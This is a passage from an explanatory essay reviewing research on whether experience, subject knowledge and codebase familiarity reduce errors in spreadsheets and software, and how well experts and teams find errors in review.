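That looks more favourable to experience than the two large studies do, but only three of the 18 studies measured experience as years in industry or education. Two of those three found better code with more experience, and the third was the study by Dieste and colleagues. The other fifteen measured work on a particular project, for instance by the number of changes a developer had contributed, which is closer to task-specific knowledge than to years of experience. The review also doesn't include the course data, and its count gives a study of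 a few dozen people the same weight as one of a thousand.

The results also depended on how researchers measured quality. Nine of the fifteen project studies counted bugs that people had identified or confirmed. Six of these linked more experience to fewer bugs, three were inconclusive, and none linked it to more bugs. The other six studies counted signs of poor design or style. Two linked more experience to fewer of these signs, three linked it to more, and one was inconclusive.

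Many of those signs come from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it and flag patterns that often cause trouble, such as an overly complicated function. Their warnings are a weak proxy for errors because the tools have no information about what the program is for. In the leasing example, the programmer who had never heard of renewal options could write a tidy program that left them out and might trigger no warnings, while the accountant's program might trigger dozens and still calculate most leases correctly. Some warnings are false alarms, and many concern how easy the code will be to maintain rather than whether it works. Lopes and colleagues therefore counted warnings in their review as technical debt, the extra work that a quick solution leaves for later, rather than as bugs.

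A year later, the same three researchers used such a tool in their own study, *Aged to Perfection?* (Lopes, Oliveira and Figueiredo, 2025). They ran SonarQube, a widely used static analysis program, on 401 public code repositories belonging to 98 developers with profiles on a freelancing site. They found no significant difference in issue density between experience levels.

Even leaving aside the problem with warnings, this is only weak evidence that experience doesn't reduce errors. The 98 developers were divided into three levels of experience, so the groups averaged about 33 people, too few to detect a modest difference reliably. Public repositories can also range from weekend experiments to paid projects, and people with different amounts of experience may well publish different kinds of work.

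The most experienced developers had the fewest issues. Those with three to five years of experience had the most, more than the novices. These differences could easily be chance, so they may not need an explanation such as overconfidence or harder assignments in mid-career. The professionals in the quasi-experiments show a similar dip in performance when sorted by experience with the language they used: those with two to five years scored 46%, compared with 69% for those with less and 66% for those with five to ten. The same people show no dip when sorted by overall programming experience.

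## Knowledge of the subject, the task and the codebase

The leasing company's two candidates were an accountant who knew the subject and a programmer who knew the code. Either kind of knowledge could reduce errors even if ten years of general practice does not.

Panko and Halverson's income statement experiment allows a rough test of subject knowledge. Among students working alone, Panko reports a cell error rate of 5.5% for general business students and 3.1% for accounting and finance students. Teams of four general business students had an even lower rate, 2.0%.

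### Accounting students and teams

The problem included a capital purchase, and accountants usually spread the cost of such a purchase over several years instead of charging it all to the first.

The table also includes a second experiment, which compared individuals with teams of three. Panko and Halverson's own figures for the first experiment differ from Panko's by a tenth of a point.

| Experiment | Builders | Models | Cell error rate | Models wrong |
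|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | General business students, alone | 42 | 5.6% | 79% |
| First | Accounting and finance students, alone | not given | 3.1% | not given |
| First | General business students, pairs | 23 | 3.8% | 78% |
| First | General business students, teams of four | 11 | 1.9% | 64% |
| Second | Undergraduates, alone | 35 | 4.6% | 86% |
| Second | Undergraduates, teams of three | 15 | 1.0% | 27% |

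Accounting and finance students made 44% fewer errors than the others, but Panko gives neither the size of their group nor a significance test. The general business students averaged 2.3 errors each, and these clustered in some students' work. If the accounting and finance students' errors clustered in the same way, a rough calculation shows that a gap this large would be significant only if their group had about fifteen or more students. Even with thirty, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points.

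A single step may explain most of the gap. General business students working alone made mechanical errors, such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell, in 1.8% of cells. They made logic errors in 4.1% of formula cells, not counting one unusual error that Panko excluded. In a model with 42 cells and 21 formulas, these rates give about 1.6 errors per student. The students averaged 2.3 in total, so the unusual error probably accounts for the other 0.7, which would mean that about seven in ten students made it. That error may well have been in the capital purchase, since most students couldn't do that step.

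If the accounting and finance students all got this step right and were otherwise no better than anyone else, their error rate would have been about 3.9%. That is two-thirds of the way from 5.5% to 3.1%, so most of their advantage could have come from knowing one thing about accounting. They might have been much further ahead on a problem with five such steps, and might have had no advantage on the wall task, which has none.

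Subject knowledge also does little to prevent some common errors. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) breaks down the errors of 82 people who each built an income statement. Logic errors made up 28% of the total, omissions 21%, slips 19% and lapses 22%. (The published shares add up to only 90%.) Many of the lapses happened when people read two years' unit costs for labour and materials and lost track of which was which, a mistake an accountant can make as easily as anyone. Even if knowing accounting prevented every logic error and omission, about half the errors would remain.

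The teams of four did at least as well as the accounting and finance students, but it isn't clear that they did better. They produced only 11 models, with about nine errors in total. Treating the errors as independent gives a 95% interval for their error rate of roughly 0.9% to 3.7%, which includes the accounting and finance students' rate of 3.1%. The teams of four made significantly fewer errors than general business students working alone, but the pairs did not.

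The second experiment is better evidence for teamwork. Panko and Halverson (2001), in *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development*, found that teams of three made 78% fewer errors than individuals. The 95% interval for the share of models that were wrong is 11% to 52% for teams and 71% to 94% for individuals, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But each model took three people's time, and the teams still did worse than they would have by adopting the right answer whenever any member had it. Teams that worked most smoothly and whose members were happiest with the group were significantly more likely to make errors, perhaps because they argued less.

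Teamwork and subject knowledge probably prevent different errors. In the first experiment, teams were very good at avoiding omissions and fairly good at avoiding what Panko and Halverson called Eureka errors, which are obvious once someone points them out. They were poor at avoiding Cassandra errors, where a member may give a correct warning that the others ignore. Panko thought the high rate of Cassandra errors was almost certainly due in part to a lack of accounting knowledge. This makes sense, since people who don't know how to treat a capital purchase can't easily tell whether a teammate's objection is right. If seven in ten teams of four got that step wrong, this mistake would account for most of their nine errors. Adding one accountant to each team might have prevented those errors.

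### What a subject expert's code gets right

An investment firm wants a program that reports a fund's average annual growth. Over four years, the fund gains 20%, loses 10%, gains 30% and loses 20%. Someone who put in $1,000 at the start ends up with 1,000 × 1.2 × 0.9 × 1.3 × 0.8, or $1,123. The average annual growth, *g*, is the steady rate that would have produced the same result:

*g* = [(1 + *r*₁)(1 + *r*₂) … (1 + *r*ₙ)]^(1/*n*) − 1 = 1.1232^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 2.9%

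where *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the returns in each of *n* years.

A programmer who knows nothing about investing might add up the four returns and divide by four, which gives 5.0%. At that rate the $1,000 would have grown to $1,216. The code does what the programmer planned, and it will pass the programmer's tests if the expected answers come from the same wrong formula.

A fund analyst knows that returns compound and would use the right formula, but could still write a loop that multiplies the returns together and stops at year *n* − 1. The program would then leave out the final year's loss and report 8.9%. (In a spreadsheet, the same slip would be a range that ends one row too soon.) Knowing about investments does nothing to prevent this. The analyst's answer is further from the truth than the programmer's here, but if the fund had broken even in its fourth year, the bad loop would have made no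 difference and nobody would have noticed the error.

In the taxonomy Panko describes, the programmer made a domain logic error, which comes from misunderstanding the subject. A wrong loop bound is a pure logic error if the analyst misunderstood loops, or a slip if the analyst mistyped the limit. The distinction matters for hiring because a subject expert can remedy only domain errors.

Scientific software offers some evidence from outside the laboratory, since its developers often know the subject very well. Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, the recordings that geologists use to map underground rock. Different firms had developed the packages independently, in the same language and from the same or similar published algorithms. The packages produced different results from the same data and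 settings, and the average disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

The firms used similar algorithms, so much of the disagreement probably came from how they coded the mathematics. Some of it may reflect defensible choices about details the algorithms left open. The experiment included no packages by programmers who knew nothing about seismology. They might have done far worse, so the experiment can't show how many errors the firms' knowledge prevented.

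Hatton also ran static analysis tools on a wide range of scientific programs in the 1990s. He found about 8 serious faults per thousand lines in C and about 12 in Fortran, or 0.8 and 1.2 per hundred. These figures are close to the bottom of the usual range for human error, but warnings from these tools are a weak proxy for errors.

### Experience with the code itself

A developer can also know a particular codebase. Most of the studies of confirmed bugs that Lopes and colleagues reviewed linked more work on a project to fewer bugs, but working on a project doesn't mean knowing all of its code. Someone who has spent five years on a program's payment system may never have opened the files that print its reports.

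In *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, Rahman and Devanbu (2011) separated experience of a particular file from experience of the whole project. Earlier studies had counted the defects in each file or module, so their data couldn't show which contributors had caused them. Rahman and Devanbu used the version history to trace who had written the lines that each bug fix repaired. Experience of the file mattered more than experience of the whole project. The faulty code was also more strongly associated with a single author's work than with the work of many. Rahman and Devanbu suggested aiming quality checks at changes by single developers who had little experience of the file.

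*Don't Touch My Code!* (Wilson, 2011) reviews a Microsoft study in which Bird and colleagues examined code ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7. They calculated each developer's share of the changes to each component, a separately compiled part of the system. They counted anyone with less than 5% as a minor contributor and used the largest share to measure how strongly one person owned the component. Components with many minor contributors tended to have more faults before release and more failures afterwards, while those with a strong owner tended to have fewer of both.

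Bird and colleagues called the minor contributors "low-expertise developers", but someone with twenty years at Microsoft would count as a minor contributor to any component they had changed only once or twice. The study is therefore evidence about task-specific knowledge. It reports correlations between ownership and failures, which can't be converted into errors per hundred lines. Ownership is still useful for prediction. At the median, 76% of the directories that ownership-based models at Microsoft flagged as buggy contained bugs, and the models flagged 60% of the buggy directories.

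The Windows result and the finding that faulty code tends to have a single author can both be true. A component may have thirty minor contributors who each write a few lines alone, without knowing the surrounding code well, so that each faulty fragment has a single author even though the component has many.

The choice of measure also affects who counts as a file's owner. *Code Ownership* (2024) distinguishes Bird's approach, which counts changes, from Rahman and Devanbu's, which counts lines. If one developer writes 900 lines of a file in a single change and another writes the remaining 100 lines in nine changes, the first owns 90% of the file by lines, but the second owns 90% by changes.

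Both measures also treat people who know the code only from reviewing it as having no experience of it. In six releases of Qt and OpenStack, two large software systems, between 67% and 86% of the developers who contributed to a module had only reviewed other people's changes, according to the abstract reprinted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Code Ownership Revisited* (2016).

### Why experienced developers can look worse

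Managers tend to give the hardest changes to the people who know the code best. This can hide the benefit of experience or even make experience look harmful. Suppose that newcomers introduce a bug in 4% of routine changes and 20% of risky ones. Experienced developers halve both rates, to 2% and 10%. If 10 of every 100 changes by newcomers are risky, they will introduce 5.6 bugs per 100 changes. If 70 of every 100 changes by experienced developers are risky, they will introduce 7.6. In a study that compared bugs per change, experienced developers would look about a third worse, even though they introduce bugs half as often in changes of the same risk.

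Tufano et al. (2015) found that, in five open-source Java projects, the developers who made bug-introducing changes had more experience with the files than those who made clean changes. These developers also made the more complex changes, and the bug-introducing changes tended to be less focused on a single topic, so the experienced developers may have had harder tasks.

The bias can also go the other way. A component that half the company depends on will attract many minor contributors, and its heavier use will expose more of its faults. If a component is already full of bugs, managers may send in outsiders to help fix them, in which case the bugs have brought in the minor contributors. Bird and colleagues allowed for each component's size, complexity and amount of change, but they couldn't allow for everything that makes one component riskier than another. To measure the benefit properly,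 a firm would have to assign similar changes at random to people who know the code and people who don't, and few firms would want to do that with a product they sell.

### How far expertise transfers

Psychologists have long explained expertise as a large store of familiar patterns. According to this view, which Dieste and colleagues describe, expertise takes years to build up and doesn't transfer from one field to another.

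McKeithen and colleagues tested the idea on programmers in 1981. Participants looked at a 31-line program for two minutes and then had three minutes to write down as much of it as they could. Experts recalled three times as much of a normal program as novices did, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the lines were scrambled. It evidently came from recognising the parts of a normal program, such as a loop that adds up a list, rather than from having much better memories in general. Each part the experts recognised took up only one place in memory.

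The study included only six experts, and recalling a program is different from writing one correctly. Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) came closer to measuring errors. They removed one line from each of several short programs and asked 94 novices and 45 advanced students to fill it in. Some of the programs followed the usual conventions and some broke them. The advanced students did much better than the novices on the conventional programs, but on the others their accuracy fell to about the novices' level.

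Familiar patterns may also improve speed more than accuracy. In an experiment by Crosby and colleagues (2002), 15 intermediate and 15 advanced programmers looked at single lines of code and said which of three standard algorithms each line came from. The two groups were equally accurate, but the advanced programmers were much faster.

Experts may therefore lose much of their advantage when they move to an unfamiliar kind of program or notation. Feitelson describes an experiment by Briand and colleagues in which students worked from design diagrams annotated in a formal language. The annotations helped the students understand and maintain the software, but only after ample training. Experienced engineers who had never used the language would probably have needed training too.

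### Measuring skill directly

A firm can avoid some of the guesswork about years and job titles by testing people on the work itself. Bergersen and colleagues (2014) had 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 Java programming tasks over two days. They used the results to build a scale of programming skill based on the Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing. For a task that a person either passes or fails, the model gives the chance of success as

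P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − *d*))

where *s* is the person's skill and *d* is the difficulty of the task. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more skill raises it to 73%, and two units to 88%. Because difficulty is part of the model, solving a hard task is stronger evidence of skill than solving an easy one. The scores took account of speed as well as quality, so they can't be read as error rates.

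Years of experience are a much cruder measure. They have a correlation of 0.36 with program comprehension, so they account for only about 13% of the variation in performance (0.36² ≈ 0.13). Feitelson recommends classifying people in experiments by their abilities and suitability for the task instead of by whether they are students or professionals.

A skill test measures only the skills it covers. The investment firm could use a Java test to find a programmer who rarely gets a loop wrong, but the test wouldn't show whether that person knows that returns compound or how well they know the firm's own code. Two days of testing is also a lot to ask of a job applicant, which may be why employers still mostly rely on the years of experience listed on a CV.

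## Whether experts are better at finding errors

People make mistakes in few of the cells or lines they write, but they miss many existing errors when they check. Panko reports that in nine spreadsheet experiments with over 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the errors on average. People inspecting program code alone find only 20% to 40% of the errors. Even proofreaders catch only 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones.

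Finding errors is a different skill from avoiding them. Someone who writes a formula to add up twelve months of sales already knows what the total should include. A reviewer has to work that out, check that the formula matches, and repeat this for hundreds of other formulas, nearly all correct. Omissions are especially hard to find because there may be no wrong cell to look at. A reviewer who knows that employers pay tax on wages might notice that a budget has no row for it. An expert could therefore be better at finding errors while making as many slips as anyone else.

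The errors that remain after a review depend on both skills:

errors left = errors made × (1 − detection rate)

If a builder makes 4 errors per hundred cells, a reviewer who finds 60% of them leaves 1.6, and one who finds 80% leaves 0.8. The better reviewer reduces the final number of errors as much as a builder who made half as many errors would. (This assumes that the reviewer repairs every error found and adds no new ones.)

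Experienced people still miss many errors. Anderson (2004) gave experienced spreadsheet developers a spreadsheet with 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. The study included no beginners for comparison.

### Knowing accounting and knowing spreadsheets

*An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) tested how well 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students found errors in six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. Some were accounting errors, such as a misunderstanding of depreciation, and others were errors in using the software, such as a formula that refers to the wrong cell. The errors were simple and conspicuous, but participants found only about 55% of them.

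The accountants were better than the students at finding accounting errors. People with spreadsheet expertise worked faster than those without it, but did no better at finding formula errors.

Galletta and colleagues reported that accounting and spreadsheet expertise both improved the overall detection rate in their experiment. People who had both found the most errors in the shortest time. Panko goes too far in summarising the experiment as showing that spreadsheet experience had no effect on how many errors people found. The spreadsheet experts may have been better at finding accounting errors, perhaps because they needed less effort to read the formulas. Or they may have been slightly better at finding both accounting and formula errors, with a difference too small to show up in the formula errors alone.

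The experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for experts in finding formula errors. If half of the 60 people were spreadsheet experts and each person looked for six formula errors, a true advantage of ten percentage points would have been statistically significant no more than about half the time.

### Thirteen professionals and 34 students

Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, found a clear advantage for professionals. They planted 42 errors in a construction company's workbook, with one sheet each for payroll, office expenses and a five-year projection. Participants had to correct the errors directly in the workbook while a program recorded every cell they selected or changed.

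The 13 professionals were eight accountants, two financial analysts, an actuary and two software developers, all of whom used spreadsheets at work. The 34 students were in the second year of an accounting and finance course.

| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| Violation of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
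| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

Under one company rule, only employees in certain categories could receive overtime pay. The instructions listed the company's rules, so finding a violation depended more on careful comparison than on knowledge of accounting.

The average professional left about 12 errors in the workbook, a third fewer than the average student, who left about 18. Professionals left 21% of the formula errors, compared with 37% for students.

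Bishop and McDaid say in their abstract that professionals "significantly outperformed students" on certain types of error, but they report no significance test. The overall gap of 14 percentage points would be significant if the standard deviation of scores within each group were below about 21 points. That is quite likely, since the scores cover 42 errors, but checking it would require the individual results.

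Neither group took much interest in spelling errors, and most of the professionals thought them irrelevant. When Howe and Simkin had earlier given 228 students a very similar workbook and told them it might contain spelling errors, the students found 66% of them. For this type of error, knowing what to look for apparently mattered far more than professional experience.

Telling reviewers what to look for can also distract them. Powell and colleagues describe a study in which Purser and Chadwick asked professionals and students to find errors, first without a list of error types and then with one. With the list, people found more of the risky practices, such as typing a constant into a formula, but fewer of the errors that made the numbers wrong. Experienced users found a much higher share of the errors than novices did.

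### Two formulas

The students did better than the professionals on one formula in the workbook. It was supposed to give a warning when office expenses exceeded a limit:

=IF(F10+F18>7000,"Exceeds Limit","Within Limit")

A note on the spreadsheet gave the correct limit, 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected the formula, compared with 58% of the students.

Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals may have understood the logic so easily that they didn't look closely at the number. Nearly all of them checked the cell exactly twice, and none corrected it on the second visit. Those who corrected it averaged 14 seconds on the first visit, only slightly longer than those who missed the error.

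This explanation is plausible, but the gap may be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 5 of the 13 professionals and about 20 of the 34 students, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in three. With 26 formula errors, it would not be surprising if the weaker group did better on one or two.

On another formula, the professionals did better. The projection sheet was supposed to take a yearly expense from cell F18 of the office expenses sheet, but its formula took the number in F10 and multiplied it by 4. The yearly figure in F18 already included that multiplication, so the formula needed two corrections. Again 38% of the professionals got it right, but only 12% of the students did. (This gap could also be chance, though a gap that large would occur only about one time in eleven.)

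Five of the 13 professionals fixed this formula. Another six noticed that it was wrong but repaired it incorrectly, and four of those six chose the right cell but still multiplied by 4. Counting errors noticed instead of errors fixed would have raised the professionals' success rate on this formula from 38% to 85%.

Repairs can also introduce new errors. In an experiment by Teo and Tan that Powell and colleagues describe, people changed some of the assumptions in spreadsheets they had built. They corrected 39% of their earlier mechanical errors, but the total number of errors rose because they made new ones. A reviewer's detection rate may therefore overstate how much good the review does if the reviewer repairs errors carelessly.

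### Was it expertise?

The students had one 60-minute class to do the task, while the professionals received the workbook by email and had no time limit. The professionals took 28 minutes on average and the students took 36, so extra time doesn't explain the professionals' advantage. But the professionals could choose a quiet moment to do the task, and nobody was there to check they worked alone. The researchers had also invited them to take part, and people who are confident with spreadsheets may be more likely to accept.

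Thoroughness may explain part of the gap. The number of cells people inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected, and Feitelson, in his summary of the experiment, notes that the professionals covered the cells more consistently. If thoroughness is the main reason, a checklist that made students look at every cell might bring them much closer to the professionals. However, the correlation exaggerates the benefit of looking, because any cell that someone edited counted as inspected, so correcting an error raised both numbers.

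Bishop and McDaid's professionals were better at finding formula errors, but the spreadsheet experts in Galletta and colleagues' 1993 experiment were not. To explain the difference, Bishop and McDaid pointed out that the 1993 experiment relied on people's own reports of their spreadsheet expertise. Putting people in the wrong group could hide much of a real difference. If real experts find 16 percentage points more formula errors than novices, but a quarter of the people in each group belong in the other, the measured gap would be only 8 points, which an experiment with 60 people would often miss.

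Job titles are not obviously a better measure of expertise than self-ratings, which predicted performance better than years of experience did in one of the programming studies Feitelson reviewed. Professionals also differ from students in several ways. The accountants in Bishop and McDaid's experiment had used spreadsheets for longer than the students, knew more accounting and had more practice in checking figures that somebody would act on. Bishop and McDaid argue that the workbook required little or no knowledge of accounting and that the students were studying the subject anyway, so accounting knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. Either skill with spreadsheets or a professional habit of careful checking could still explain it.

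Neither experiment measured reviewing experience, which is probably the most relevant kind. Someone can build spreadsheets for ten years without ever inspecting a colleague's. Powell and colleagues cite experiments by Teo and Lee-Partridge in which people got better at finding errors with practice, especially logic errors and omissions.

### Three students instead of one professional

Bishop and McDaid also estimated how many errors groups of students might correct. They took every possible combination of three from their 34 students and counted the errors that at least one of the three had corrected. The average was 81% of the errors, compared with 72% for a single professional.

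This is a calculation, not a test of real teams, and it assumes that the group keeps every correct repair that any member makes. In a real meeting, a student who has found the right answer may fail to persuade the other two, as happened with the Cassandra errors in Panko and Halverson's teams. The students might also have three different repairs for the same formula and no way to tell which is right.

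Still, a test with real teams gave a similar figure. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko had 60 undergraduates inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. The groups never found an error that all their members had missed when working alone, so the whole benefit came from pooling the errors that members had already found.

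Pooling helps less than one might expect, because people tend to miss the same errors. If each student had a 58% chance of correcting each error, independently of the others, three students would together correct

1 − (1 − 0.58)³ ≈ 93%

The actual figure was 81%, because some errors were hard for nearly everyone. For the spending limit, a random group of three students would have a 94% chance of including someone who corrected the formula, compared with 38% for a single professional. Only about four of the 34 students corrected the projection formula, so the group's chance would be 32%, slightly worse than a single professional's 38%. Extra reviewers are therefore a good remedy for errors that anyone could find but many people overlook, though they are a poor substitute for a reviewer who can solve a problem that most of them can't.

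Three students working for 36 minutes each would spend 108 minutes in total, even without a meeting, while two professionals would need 56 minutes. Bishop and McDaid give no figure for how many errors two professionals would correct between them.

### Inspecting program code

Software firms usually inspect code in teams of three to five because single inspectors find so few errors. If each inspector independently found 30% of the errors, three would together find 66% and five would find 83%. Single inspectors may find a smaller share of errors than inspectors in spreadsheet experiments do, because most of those experiments use small, tidy spreadsheets with planted errors.

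Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing The Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, tested whether experience matters more for some fault-finding techniques than for others. They had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs using three techniques. In code reading, people worked out what each piece of the code did, built a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification and checked the outputs. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once.

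According to Feitelson, code reading gave better results than testing for the professionals but not for the students. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, a NASA report that apparently covers the professionals' part of the experiment, found that code reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost. Experience probably helps more with reading than with testing, because a reader has to work out what the code will do, whereas running a test shows when an output is wrong.

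Basili and Selby also sorted people into levels of expertise, based on years of experience, academic performance and, for the professionals, their managers' opinions. The differences between levels were less consistent than those between professionals and students. This could mean that experience beyond the first professional job adds little, but the classification was rough and some groups were small, with only eight professionals counted as advanced.

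In other experiments, experienced people did much better. McMeekin and colleagues compared three inspection techniques with 36 students and 26 professionals. The techniques made no significant difference, but the professionals found about twice as many defects as the students. Gugerty and Olson gave ten novices and ten skilled programmers a program with a bug. The skilled programmers were faster, found the bug more often, and hardly ever introduced new bugs while looking for it.

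Some techniques work only for people with enough training to use them. In defect-based reading, reviewers express a system's requirements as a state machine, a formal description of the system's possible states and what moves it from one to another. Feitelson cites a review of five experiments on this technique. The two with graduate students and practitioners found a benefit, but the three with undergraduates did not. Validating logical specifications may also require training, since reviewers have to be able to read the logic.

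### Recent studies of code review

Most software teams now have a colleague read each change before it becomes part of the program. Recent experiments on code review tend to compare tools or ways of presenting the code rather than reviewers with different levels of experience. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes several of them. In one, 183 students reviewed Python code with or without game-like features in the review tool, and the features made no difference to the quality of the reviews. In another, 85 practitioners and students reviewed code with or without first seeing other reviewers' comments. In the paper's own experiment, 29 professionals carried out 72 reviews, some with the help of an automatically generated review.

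Working memory may matter as well as experience. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that reviewers with greater working memory capacity were better at finding delocalised defects, which can be seen only by reading code in several places together. The error in the projection formula in Bishop and McDaid's workbook was of this kind, since people had to look at another sheet to see it.

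Most of the recent evidence on reviewers' experience comes from records of real projects. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) cites research that linked more experienced reviewers to fewer bugs. These records have the same weakness as those on authors' experience, because teams don't assign reviewers to changes at random.

The same paper describes a study of what made review comments useful. The reviewer's prior coding experience had the largest positive effect, while having written or reviewed the file before had no significant association with usefulness. This is surprising because Rahman and Devanbu found that experience with the file mattered more for avoiding bugs than experience with the whole project. A reviewer may need less local knowledge than an author because the change and the surrounding code are on the screen.

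But a comment can be useful without identifying a fault. Mäntylä and Lassenius, whose work Feitelson reviews, classified the defects that professionals and students reported in code reviews. Of the professionals' reports, 71% concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, and 21% concerned faults in what it did. For students, the figures were 77% and 13%. A reviewer could therefore write many useful comments about names and structure and still miss most of the errors that make a program give the wrong answer.

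## Why error rates stop falling with experience

Beginners improve quickly, but programmers' years in industry had no clear effect on the quality of their code, and experienced spreadsheet builders still made errors on problems they considered easy. Practice may prevent only some kinds of error, and people may learn little from errors they never notice. Experts may also use their skill to work faster and take on harder problems instead of making fewer errors.

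### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason drew the distinction between slips, lapses and mistakes. Slips and lapses are errors in carrying out a good plan, whereas in a mistake the plan itself is wrong.

Suppose that a shop has a list of 40 prices that include a 20% sales tax, and the bookkeeper wants to know the prices before tax. The first price is in cell B2 and the tax rate is in F1. The right formula is

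=B2/(1+$F$1)

which turns a price of $60 into $50. The dollar signs keep the formula pointing at F1 when the bookkeeper copies it down the column.

A bookkeeper who thinks that removing a 20% tax means taking 20% off the price will write =B2*(1-$F$1), which gives $48. This is a mistake. Someone who knows the right formula but clicks on B3 instead of B2 has made a slip. Someone who means to add the dollar signs but forgets has made a lapse. The first price will be right, but the copied formulas will refer to the empty cells below F1, treat the tax rate as zero and leave the other 39 prices unchanged. (A beginner who doesn't know what dollar signs do would produce the same 39 wrong cells by making a mistake, so researchers can't always tell the types apart from the finished spreadsheet.)

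Practice helps most with mistakes. After someone explains why the answer is $50, the bookkeeper will probably not take off 20% again. After a few hundred price lists, the bookkeeper can type the formula while thinking about the next column, which saves time but leaves less attention for noticing a wrong click or a missing dollar sign. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe intuitive judgments, including skilled ones, as automatic and almost effortless. Monitoring one's own work takes effort, and people do it worse while doing another demanding task.

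Students' errors give a rough idea of how much practice could reduce the error rate by preventing mistakes alone. Panko reports that logic errors made up 45% of the total in his experiment with teams and 44% in the wall experiment with Sprague. If practice prevented every logic error and nothing else, inexperienced people would make about 1.8 times as many errors as experienced ones, which is close to the factor of two that some comparisons have found. The match may be a coincidence, because practice wouldn't prevent every logic error, and some omissions come from misunderstanding the problem.

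The errors in the NYNEX capital budget fit this account less well. People who built spreadsheets for a telephone company should have made mostly slips and lapses, but Panko says the inspectors found mostly logic errors. The builders may have caught many of their slips, which are often easier to notice than logic errors. The errors also clustered in a few modules, so a few misunderstandings may have caused many of them.

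Slips can persist after a great deal of practice. Panko mentions a study in which drivers hit the wrong pedal about once an hour, surprising the researchers, who had worried that it would happen too rarely to measure. But practice may make slips less common. Panko also cites several studies with an error ratio of about two to one, including a comparison of novice and skilled typists. Copying a text involves almost no planning, so most of the typists' errors were probably slips.

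Knowledge doesn't prevent every mistake, either. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents for the ball, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get it wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Nearly all of them must know enough arithmetic to check their answer, but many don't because it feels right.

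Professionals can make the same kind of mistake in their own field. In 1969, Tversky and Kahneman asked experts in research methods and statistics how many cases they would include in various experiments. The experts, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, made poor choices when they relied on intuition instead of applying rules they knew. Tversky and Kahneman recommended that researchers calculate the number of cases.

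### Errors without feedback

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied its successes, such as fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert needs enough opportunity to learn them. They say good feedback also helps.

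Spreadsheets and programs are very predictable. A formula that refers to the wrong cell will give the same wrong answer every time, unlike a stock, which may rise or fall whatever the trader does. But these errors are hard to learn from because a wrong number often looks much like a right one.

Suppose an analyst writes 3,000 formulas a year, gets 4% of them wrong and immediately notices half of those errors. The other 60 remain in the spreadsheets. If a colleague checks a tenth of the work and finds 60% of the errors in it, the analyst will hear about roughly four of the 60, or none if the colleague quietly fixes them, as reviewers often do. Most analysts probably get even less feedback than this, since Panko says studies since the 1980s have found that spreadsheets are rarely inspected in detail.

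Doubt doesn't reliably alert people to their own errors. According to Panko, Allwood (1984) watched people solve statistical problems and found that many of the errors they missed had aroused no suspicion. They caught many others only because they happened to pause and check their recent work. People therefore remember the errors they fixed but don't know how many they missed, so a long career can easily make them more confident without making them more accurate.

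Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. Business has milder versions of this. If an estimator at a firm forgot the second worker, as some students did in the wall task, the bid would be below cost but might well win the contract, and the estimator might get the credit. The firm would discover the loss when it paid the wages, but might never trace it to the spreadsheet.

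Lack of feedback could also explain why someone can be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Auditors, for instance, may do well with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much less well with signs of fraud. A spreadsheet builder might become good at laying out a model clearly, because colleagues complain when they can't follow it, but get no better at remembering to include every cost.

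The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that experts owe their skill to deliberate practice rather than time on the job. According to Dieste and colleagues' summary of his work, merely carrying out an activity doesn't seem to improve performance, and some people get worse as they gain experience. A programmer practising deliberately might write twenty loops with awkward starting and stopping conditions, test them all and study the failures, whereas at work they would write one loop, see that it seemed to run, and move on.

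Students do exercises designed to teach them, and someone marks the results. This could explain why, in the experiments, only years spent programming in education were associated with better code, though that contrast was uncertain. But the experiments used small, fully described problems, which probably resembled university exercises more than ordinary work.

Lack of feedback explains persistent mistakes better than it explains persistent slips. Someone who believes that removing a 20% tax means taking off 20% will go on believing it until somebody objects. But people also keep making errors that they always find out about. Syntax errors were common in the engineers' logs from the Personal Software Process course, although compilers had presumably been pointing out such errors for as long as these engineers had been programming. A driver who hits the wrong pedal also finds out at once, and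 someone who clicks on the wrong cell already knows which cell was right.

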